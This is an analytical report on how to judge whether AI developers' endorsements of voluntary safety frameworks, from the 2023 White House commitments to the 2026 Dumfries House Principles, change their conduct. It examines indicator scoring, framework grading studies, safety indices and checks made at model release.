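# Do AI Developers' Endorsements of Non-Binding Safety Frameworks Change Their Conduct?

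## What it means to endorse a non-binding safety framework

A non-binding AI safety framework is a set of safety commitments or principles for companies that develop AI that carries no legal penalty of its own for breach. A firm endorses a framework when it states publicly, by signature or announcement, that it supports or will follow it. A firm that does so formally is a signatory. Since July 2023, the firms that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have endorsed a series of these frameworks, mostly at the invitation of governments. The most recent are an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026.

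Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an endorsement changes a developer's conduct. Suppose a developer signs a text that calls for safety testing before release. A year later, it tests a new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, finds the result worrying, and delays the release for a month to add safeguards. The developer has kept its commitment, but it may have planned the test long before anyone asked it to sign, or a large customer or a new law may have required the test. If one of those reasons fully explains the delay, the signature had no effect on it, and a government that settled for the signature gained very little.

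### Signing, adopting, complying, and complying because of the signature

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Here, "frontier" means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Firm A, a hypothetical signatory, will serve as an example.

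In May 2024 Firm A endorses the commitments. All it has produced so far is a statement.

In January 2025 it adopts a frontier safety framework as internal policy. This is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. (The Seoul text that firms endorse is also called a framework.) Much of such a policy consists of what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the firm tightens its security and restricts how people can use the model.

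In June 2025 Firm A finishes a new model, runs the test, finds that the model has crossed the threshold and adds the safeguards before release. Firm A has complied, because compliance means that a signatory's conduct matches the framework's terms, whatever the reason.

The compliance effect is only the part of Firm A's conduct that would have been different if it had not endorsed the framework. If the firm's biologists had run this test on every model since 2023 and would have continued without the endorsement, the firm complies fully but the compliance effect on testing is zero.

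One firm can comply more fully than another even though signing changed its conduct less. Suppose an assessor turns the Seoul text into ten yes-or-no indicators, each derived from the wording of a commitment. Firm A passes nine and would have passed eight without signing. Firm B passes five and would have passed one. Signing therefore added one pass at Firm A and four at Firm B, so a ranking by compliance would put the firms in the wrong order for judging the effect of signing.

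The eight and the one in that example describe the counterfactual, which is what the same firm would have done over the same period without endorsing. An assessor can look up the nine and the five, at least in principle, but has to estimate the eight and the one because nobody can observe them. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from making those estimates.

It is sometimes unclear whether a company has endorsed a framework at all. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories of the Dumfries House Principles. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, an article on a small technology site, reports that the document has no list of signatories. Company representatives attended the launch and some made friendly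 remarks, but this is weaker than signing. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes George Osborne of OpenAI on the responsibility of developers "to ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". His remark does not bind OpenAI to any of the ten principles, so an assessor should record it as a weak endorsement and should not treat a later departure from one of the principles as a broken promise as serious as a missed Seoul deadline.

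### The main frameworks

| Framework | Convener | Signatories | Does the text provide for checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments (July 2023) | US government | 7 at launch, more later | No outside check of compliance |
| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) | G7 governments | No signing procedure; at least 20 developers have published reports | Self-reporting, through a common reporting framework added later |
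| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | UK and South Korea | 16 at launch, more by February 2025 | Self-reporting |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | European Commission | 27 as of December 2025 | Yes: access for the EU's AI Office and for outside evaluators |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | US government | 6 companies | Yes: an external auditor or evaluator for each firm |
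| Dumfries House Principles (4 December 2026) | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | No list reported; at least 6 firms at the launch | No |

The signatory counts measure different things in different rows. The G7 figure is the number of developers that have filed public reports on their risk management, which takes more work than signing. The EU figure is the number of signatories that Bengio and colleagues list. Their list does not include Meta, although Meta signed in Seoul and at the White House.

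Under the Seoul text, a signatory explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether it follows its own frontier safety framework. Such an assessment by an outside body, called a third-party compliance review, is therefore optional, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found few of them and no standardised audits. The 2026 accord includes an outside auditor or evaluator, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, so two firms could both pass quite different examinations.

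The table doesn't show who wrote each text. A framework is co-drafted if the endorsing firm wrote or negotiated the text, alone or with others, and external if others settled the text, even if they consulted the firm. The Dumfries House Principles, which came out of confidential talks with the companies, are closer to co-drafted than external.

The EU Code is only partly voluntary. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but the EU AI Act is binding law. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that the Code is guidance firms can use to demonstrate that they meet the Act's duties. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe and declines to sign must still satisfy the Act and find another way to show that it does. So when a signatory assesses a model for systemic risk, it may be doing so solely because the Act requires it.

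Signing could still affect a firm's conduct, because the Code is more specific than the law. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, a signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and gives independent evaluators free access to the model. A firm that does those things on that timetable may well be doing them because it signed. An assessor would look for the effect of signing in details like these rather than in the broad duties, which the Act already imposes.

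Any measurement of an endorsement's effect should start by identifying the framework's additional duties, which are those the firm was not already performing, had not already promised to perform and was not legally required to perform. An endorsement can have a clear compliance effect only on these duties. For the rest, it can at most stop a firm from backsliding, which has some value but is much harder to detect.

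### How an endorsement could change conduct

The most familiar way an endorsement could change conduct is through reputation. Skipping a safety test is a questionable choice, but a company that promised the test at a summit has also broken its word, and journalists, customers and its own employees can say so. This only works where somebody can see the breach. If reputation drives conduct, signatories should therefore keep visible promises better than hidden ones, and should act close to the dates when people are watching. The Seoul deadline partly fits this pattern, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, the year the deadline fell. But in the same year the EU published its Code and California set legal transparency requirements for safety frameworks, so we can't tell from the count which of the three led the companies to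 act.

Endorsement could also help safety staff win arguments inside the company. A head of safety who wants two more weeks of testing before a launch has a stronger case citing a text the chief executive has signed than offering a personal judgement about risk. The Seoul commitments provide fairly concrete language to cite, since signatories undertake to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. The evidence of this effect would be mostly internal: new posts, larger testing budgets or a right to delay a launch, appearing after the signature and in the areas the text covers. Testimony from former employees could reveal it. Firms where safety staff already won most of these arguments should change little.

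Assurance about rivals is a different sort of mechanism, because it depends on what other firms sign. Testing takes time, and a developer willing to test may fear that a competitor will ship first. As an invented example, suppose a firm gains 3 from catching a dangerous flaw before release. Testing costs it 1 in lost sales if its rival also stops to test, and 5 if the rival does not. If the firm thinks the rival will test with probability *p*, its expected gain from testing is 3 − *p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A joint pledge therefore changes the firm's conduct only if it raises *p* from below one half to above it. Firms should start testing together when the last important competitor signs, and stop together when one of them visibly defects. Since *p* is a belief about what a rival does in private, the mechanism should be stronger where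 the framework provides for outside checking.

A non-binding framework carries no penalty of its own, but a firm can be penalized for making false statements about its own practice. US law forbids companies to deceive their customers and lets investors sue over misleading claims. A firm that says it tests every model, but doesn't, takes on a legal risk that a silent firm avoids. If firms care about this risk, their practice should match their specific factual claims more closely than their aspirations. The risk should also affect how they word their statements, because lawyers worried about exposure may find it cheaper to water down a statement than to make the firm's practice match it.

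### How it could fail to

Selection means that firms already doing what a framework calls for are more likely to endorse it. There is direct evidence of this for the Seoul commitments. Leading developers, including DeepMind, had published safety policies on 27 October 2023, almost seven months before the summit, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Under the official announcement of the commitments, reprinted in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", so a firm whose existing policy already covered the commitments had no additional duty to publish. If selection is at work, such a firm's conduct should change little after it signs, and signatories should already have differed from non-signatories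 before any of them were asked to sign.

Firms published their 2023 policies at the request of the British Technology Secretary. That government pressure may have worked, leaving little for the 2024 Seoul signature to change. If so, evidence that the signatories would have acted the same way without signing would show that this signature added little, but not that asking firms for commitments is useless.

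Vague text disables most of the helpful mechanisms. The Dumfries House Principles include the line "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). It is hard to name an act that would clearly breach it. Without a recognisable breach, a firm's reputation doesn't suffer, its safety team has nothing firm to cite, and a court has no false statement to examine. The drafters were not trying to write rules, though; IT-Online describes the aim as framing values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Where vagueness is the problem, two careful assessors can be expected to reach different verdicts on the same conduct, and every firm should be able to claim compliance without changing anything. Some of the text is more precise. An assessor could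 test the principle, reported by Faisal, that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human.

A firm may also publish a policy and then not follow it. Writing a policy is easier than delaying a product, and the policy is what outsiders see. In an earlier pledge, made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Six months is not long, and the report shows that the firms were slow, not that they refused, but agreeing to the pledge had not by itself changed their practice.

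This failure would produce good marks on documents and poor marks on demanding work that outsiders cannot see, and the reputational mechanism would produce almost the same pattern. An assessor who sees only the visible items cannot tell whether a firm has made real changes because of its reputation or has learned which items people look at. Distinguishing the two requires evidence on the hidden items, which is scarce. Bengio and colleagues list how far firms meet their voluntary commitments among the open evidence gaps.

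The last way a pledge can fail could make its effect negative. If legislators drop a stricter law because of a pledge, firms may keep the pledge perfectly and still do less than they would have done without it. Officials sometimes treat pledges as an answer to demands for legislation. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms of the 2026 accord were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Signs of this effect would be companies citing their pledges when they lobby against a bill, and bills stalling soon after a signing ceremony.

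Pledges can also be a step towards law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California's requirements cover the same kind of safety framework that companies had first published voluntarily. If the voluntary practice made that law easier to pass, its largest effect would be on the conduct of firms that never signed anything, and a comparison of signatories with non-signatories would miss it.

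## Turning a pledge into indicators and scoring them

To measure how far a firm complies with a pledge, an assessor has to start with the wording. Most pledges mix actions with aims, and nobody can look up whether a firm has achieved an aim. Assessors usually break the text into indicators, search for evidence on each one and count how many the firm passes. This involves many choices, some of which change a firm's score by more than the gap between it and the next firm in the ranking.

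### Taking a sentence apart

A usable indicator has six parts. The operative verb states what has to happen. "Publish" is an act that can be dated, while "work toward" covers anything from a first meeting to a finished programme. The actor is whoever has to do it, and the object is what they have to publish, test or protect. The scope limits the duty to certain models, products or risks. The deadline is the date after which not having acted counts as a failure. The sixth part is the evidence required for a pass, which the assessor has to decide, preferably before looking for it.

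Two clauses from the 2023 White House commitments show how much the parts of a pledge can vary. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. In the fourth, they commit "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.

| Part | Trust and safety clause | Bug bounty clause |
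|---|---|---|
| Operative verb | "empowering", softened by "generally" | "include" |
| Actor | The company, with no person or body inside it named | The company |
| Object | Trust and safety teams | The company's AI systems |
| Scope | None | Bounty programmes that already exist |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Sufficient evidence | Unclear: a budget, a veto over launches, a job title? | Programme rules that list an AI product |

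Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned both clauses into pass-or-fail tests to score all 16 companies that had made the commitments. To pass the trust and safety clause, a company had to explicitly identify a trust and safety team and document that it had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. The scorers credited them with including trust and safety assessments in their pre-launch process and authorising their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. Anthropic failed because, although it had published a company-wide goal of accelerating safety work, the scorers found no evidence that it had empowered a trust and safety team.

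These criteria are reasonable, but the White House didn't write them. A more lenient assessor might require only that a relevant team exists. Adobe, which failed despite describing an AI ethics engineering team it had created four years earlier, could then pass. A stricter assessor might require a documented case of the team delaying a launch, and perhaps no company would pass. Because the same eight or nine words allow all these readings, the best an assessor can do is write a lenient and a strict test in advance, score companies on both, and publish both results together.

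The bug bounty clause is much less open to interpretation. Adobe passed because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce claimed credit for its own bounty programme but failed because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Two careful scorers would probably agree on both results, and Salesforce could pass by adding a line to the programme's rules saying that it covers those systems.

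The same commitment also includes setting up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in a company's AI, which Wang and colleagues made a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each met one of the two indicators and scored 50%. But a company that extends an existing bounty to AI could fairly argue that it doesn't need a second one. If either action were enough, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%, because eight of the 16 companies did at least one.

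Weak verbs are another difficulty. In the second commitment, companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". Taken literally, a company could keep this promise just by making a start. Wang and colleagues instead looked for actual sharing beyond what the company had made public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing with governments, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers did not count that as information sharing. This test is much more useful in practice than the literal one, but a company that fails it has not clearly broken its promise.

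Neither clause in the table has a deadline, so a company that has done nothing can always say it is still working on it. A deadline removes this defence. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. On 1 January, an assessor can ask each developer for its auditor's name.

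### Which models a promise covers

The White House changed which models its commitments covered within two months. The text that seven companies signed in July 2023 applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the models at that frontier. The text that eight more companies signed in September applied to models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company".

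The invented firms and scores below show what difference this makes. Suppose that a single test could rank all models and that the best model in the world in July 2023 scored 100 on it.

| Release | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Firm C, whose best model scores 40, releases one that scores 60 | Outside | Inside |
| Firm D, whose best model scores 100, releases one that scores 110 | Inside | Inside |
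| Firm D then releases a cheaper model that scores 90 | Outside | Outside |
| Rivals reach 130, and Firm D releases a model that scores 120 | Depends on "current" | Inside |

Under the July wording, Firm C could skip red-teaming (having testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour) without breaking any promise. A company far behind the frontier could have signed that text and had no duties for its next several models, whereas under the September wording it would have a duty immediately.

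The result in the last row depends on what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at 100 and the commitment covers Firm D's new model. If it refers to the day of release, the threshold has risen to 130, and a developer is released from its commitments if it falls behind its rivals. The September wording is ambiguous in the same way, though less so, because a firm's most advanced model could be the one it had when it signed or the one it has now. Neither wording covers Firm D's cheaper model, although more people may end up using that model than the flagship.

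Wang and colleagues handled scope by judging each company on one flagship model, the most prominent or capable one it had at the end of 2024. They accept that the commitments may also cover other models. A July signatory's flagship, however, might be less capable than the industry frontier and so fall outside the text the company signed. An assessor can still give such a company a zero for a missing red-teaming report, and the zero is informative about its practices. But before calling it a broken promise, the assessor has to check which version the company signed and how its model compared with the frontier.

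### Sixteen firms and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, and attached a verbatim excerpt of the White House text to each. Applying them to 16 companies gives 480 scores. For this approach, they drew on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring score of what developers disclose about their models.

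They used only evidence that companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024: blog posts, technical reports, safety policies, bounty rules, and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities, limits and tests). They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This is fair because every company controls what it publishes, but it also lets a company raise its score by writing more. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran an automated web search for each cell and reviewed the results. Two of them then independently scored all 480 cells, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole group discussed any disagreements. They published the final scores with their reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate.

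OpenAI came first with 25 passes out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic had 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Apple came last with four, or 13%, although it had signed only in July 2024 and had five months to show anything for it. The mean was a little over half. Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored higher on average than the rest. The averages for the eight commitments vary more than the mean suggests:

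| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and proof of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Bounties and other outside reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The middle column determines how much each commitment counts toward the overall score. Public reporting supplies seven of the 30 indicators, so it counts for more than twice as much as the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to have the model). Reporting counts for more because the White House wrote more sentences about it, not because anyone judged it more than twice as important. Google leads Microsoft 77% to 73% when every indicator counts equally,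 but Microsoft leads 74% to 72% when every commitment counts equally.

On some indicators, all 16 companies scored the same. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company selling a product will describe what it can do. All of them also passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing safety practices, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. None passed the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

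The score measures compliance, not the pledge's effect on it. The automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did, so a company could pass because of a practice it already had before signing.

The mean score that Wang and colleagues report differs between versions of the study. It is 52% on the proceedings' web page, 53% in the preprint's abstract, 54% in the proceedings paper's abstract, and 53.3% in the results section of both papers. Most of these figures can be reconstructed from the published scores. The company scores in the running text add up to 252 passes out of 480, or 52.5%, while the published grid of individual cells adds up to 256, or 53.3%. Neither count matches the 54%. Of the four extra passes in the grid, three belong to Palantir and one to Scale AI.

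Palantir's three cells also explain a larger discrepancy, in the average score for securing model weights. All the abstracts give 17%, while the results sections give 22.9%. In the grid, Palantir passes all three indicators, which makes 11 passes out of 48, or 22.9%. In the text, Palantir is one of 11 companies that score zero, which leaves eight passes, or 17%. The text also says that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic indicated it had an insider-threat programme. Both statements would be false if the grid were right about Palantir, so the lower figure fits more of the paper. The choice hardly matters for most purposes, because this commitment has the lowest average with either figure.

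### What a zero means

In this scoring system, a zero means that the search found insufficient public evidence. The company may do nothing, or it may do a great deal without disclosing it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to tell the public how they were carrying out their pledges. They also have good reasons to keep security details private, because describing exactly how they detect disloyal employees would help those employees avoid detection.

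Public evidence supported a pass in eight of the 48 cells on model-weight security, so 17% is a lower bound on the share with good practice. People outside the companies don't know how far above that the true share could be. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company passed each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible without revealing too much. That is a good reason to ask companies to disclose more, but a company that discloses nothing may still have good security.

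Even the lower bound depends on companies telling the truth. Microsoft and OpenAI earned passes by stating that they had secure research environments and access controls, but no one inspected the environments or the controls. If a company's published claim is false, its real conduct is worse than its score suggests.

An assessor can describe what outsiders know more accurately by separating zeros given for insufficient evidence from zeros given for no evidence, and reporting a range instead of a single score. Adobe passed 11 indicators and failed 19. For nine of the failures, the scorers found something but judged it insufficient. Adobe did red-team Firefly internally, for example, but it was unclear which risks it had looked for. For the other ten, they found no relevant evidence. Three of those ten concern public reporting, and Adobe failed these by not publishing what it had promised to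 publish. On the remaining seven, including all three on model weights, Adobe may or may not have acted. If the nine judgements are correct, Adobe's compliance is therefore between 11 and 18 out of 30, or 37% to 60%. (This range is calculated from the published table and does not appear in the paper.) The top of the range is unlikely, because one of the seven indicators is about educating citizens, and a public education programme would probably have left evidence that the scorers could find.

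### Passing because the duty does not apply

Watermarking has the highest average in the table, at 92.2%. A watermark here is a hidden signal that identifies an image or recording as AI-generated, and the commitment covers only sound and pictures. Half of the 16 companies had no models that produced either. Anthropic was one of them, and the scorers passed it on all four indicators by default.

The eight companies that did have such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the highest average for any commitment. This commitment would therefore have ranked first even without the default passes, which raised its average by eight points. The eight companies' cells in the grid show 27 passes out of 32, or 84.4%, but Wang and colleagues probably excluded Amazon's audio cell, which it passed because its Nova models had no audio. That leaves 26 passes out of 31, which matches the published figure.

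The default passes also affect the overall scores. Without its four, Anthropic has 20 out of 26, or 76.9%, instead of 24 out of 30, or 80%. Its lead of more than three points over Google, which had to earn its watermarking points and has 76.7%, nearly disappears. If the default passes of all eight companies without audio or image models are excluded, the share of passes across the whole study falls from 53.3% to exactly 50%.

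It is better to mark such cells "not applicable" and leave them out of both the passes and the total, although the companies then no longer share a common denominator and somebody has to decide which duties apply to which companies. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the commitments, which the White House worded in essentially the same way for companies in very different businesses. They note that the duty to protect model weights made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. Those companies received zeros for weight security, while companies without image generators received ones for watermarking. A duty that doesn't fit a company can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the scorers' default.

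### How far two readers agree

The two scorers gave the same initial verdict on 363 of the 480 cells, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring every cell by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the raw rate overstates how consistent the scorers were.

A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

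κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each scorer passes about half of the cells, they both pass a given cell by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 and both fail it with the same probability, so chance agreement is 0.5. Then κ = (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.51, about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). This figure is calculated from the published agreement rate, not taken from the paper, and it assumes that both scorers passed roughly the share of cells that passed in the end.

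The correction matters even more when scorers pass nearly every cell. If each scorer had passed 90% of the cells, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, so 75.6% agreement would have been lower than chance would produce.

The final scores should be more reliable than the initial ones, because the group discussed each of the 117 disputed cells and tightened its criteria as it went. But the same people wrote the rubric and settled the disputes, and another group could settle them differently. About seven cells per company were disputed, and each cell is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI's one-cell lead over Anthropic is therefore too small to be meaningful, but no plausible rescoring would erase its 21-cell lead over Apple.

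Disagreement between scorers can also reveal problems in the pledge itself. Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies had published. They scored vague clauses generously, giving credit for any constructive step even if the company was also doing something that worked against the clause's aim. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If a future study published its agreement rate for each clause, a government would know to rewrite the clauses with the lowest rates before asking anyone else to sign.

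### Grading the promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification (finding out what could go wrong), risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk the company will accept and how it would measure it), risk treatment (the safeguards), and risk governance (who decides and who checks).

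This study allows partial credit, unlike the White House study. Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the document addresses it. A commitment worded as "we will" earns more than one worded as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the dimensions between them for the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the results for consistency across companies.

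The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has the highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere has the lowest at 8%.

| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

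The "peer ceiling" is the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. Overall it is 54%, three times the median. Since some company has already written each of these provisions, the others can't easily claim that such commitments are impossible. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk is zero, while Anthropic scores 75%.

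The 18% figure rates companies against criteria that Stelling and colleagues derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than against the Seoul text. They describe these criteria as aspirational. A company could do everything it agreed to in Seoul and still score badly, so the figure should not be read as the share of promises that companies keep.

The scores also do not measure conduct. Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents commit a company to do, and they note that a company may do more than it writes down, or less. They cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. In a study of this kind, a company earns credit for the commitment and loses none for the release. It can also earn credit for a badly designed commitment. A company that defines a danger threshold gets points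 even if the threshold is so high that no model would cross it until too late.

Grading companies on their practice rather than the text of their frameworks can change which one scores higher. Meta scores 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which also covers matters outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

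SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is an awkward position for a grader. The study also leaves out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had committed to publish frameworks but had not done so. Counting each of them as a zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. Leaving them out makes sense for judging how good the published frameworks are, but an assessment of what the Seoul pledge produced should include them.

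### An index that grades both

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. The index measures both promises and conduct, but in different domains. The Risk Assessment domain covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". The Safety Frameworks domain uses the same four dimensions as SaferAI's study and mostly covers what companies have promised to do.

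| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment (conduct) | Safety Frameworks (promises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Five of the nine companies have a better grade for their promises than for their testing, and only Google DeepMind has a worse one. This is roughly what one would expect if writing policies is easier than carrying them out, but the evidence is weak because the differences are a single step on the grading scale and a C may not mean the same in both columns. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published frameworks, and their grades in the last column largely reflect Chinese regulation.

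The overall grade is a flawed measure for studying the effect of endorsements. Half of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain concern voluntary commitments, including the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice and reporting under the G7 process. If companies earn credit there for taking part, signatories will have higher overall grades partly because they signed. Comparing their grades with those of non-signatories would then show an apparent effect of signing even if no company had changed anything else. The Risk Assessment grade avoids this problem, so it is the better measure.

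Missing evidence is also a problem here. The institute surveyed companies to fill gaps in the public record. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and they have the four lowest overall scores. Poor practice could explain both the lack of response and the low scores, but the scores may also be low because the institute had less evidence in these companies' favour. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objects that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for others to download and modify. The same complaint arose over the White House commitments, but it is weaker coming from Mistral, which had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

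The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the finding suggests that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A company that deletes a pledge it was about to break will score better against its current framework than it would have against the old one. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed revisions that weakened commitments without a change log or a stated reason. An assessor should therefore save a dated copy of each text on the day a company endorses it, and score later conduct against both that copy and the latest version.

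## Checking conduct when models are released

A published frontier safety framework is weak evidence of a firm's conduct. Much of it describes what the firm will do if something happens. A firm that promises tighter security once a model can help a novice build a biological weapon can keep that promise for years without doing anything, as long as none of its models reaches that capability. The firm also writes the framework and decides when to revise it, and often only its own staff know whether the firm follows it.

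The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) separates firms that have published a framework from firms that have put one into practice. Anthropic and xAI have the best rating, "substantially implemented", but it relies on the companies' own survey answers. At the end of August 2025, TIME reported that xAI had still not released any safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July. xAI may have caught up before it answered the survey, or it may have run its tests without writing them up, and outsiders can't tell which from the rating.

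An assessor has more evidence to examine when a model is released. Under the Seoul text, signatories assess a model's risks at several stages, including "before deploying that model or system", so part of the commitment is due by a known date. Developers also tend to publish a model card (some call it a system card) around then. The assessor can compare the card with the framework and check when each appeared.

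An assessor has to compare a developer's conduct with the framework that was in force on release day. In *Published company policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from February 2026 or later. OpenAI revised its framework in the same week of April 2025 that it released its o3 and o4-mini models (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). An assessor who used the wrong version could report a breach that never happened.

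Checking at release also misses models that a firm uses only internally, although the Seoul text covers risks "across the AI lifecycle".

### What signatories published for the Paris summit

The only Seoul commitment with a firm deadline was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original 16, and the British government added names to its official page on 7 February, three days before the deadline.

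METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what all 20 have published:

| Outcome | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (as a draft) | Magic |
| Published soon afterwards | None | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had not published | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

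The first row comes from an early version of METR's list, which had 11 policies and showed Nvidia as missing. The row could therefore include a company that was a few days late. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted Nvidia's policy as the twelfth. The total was still 12 in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

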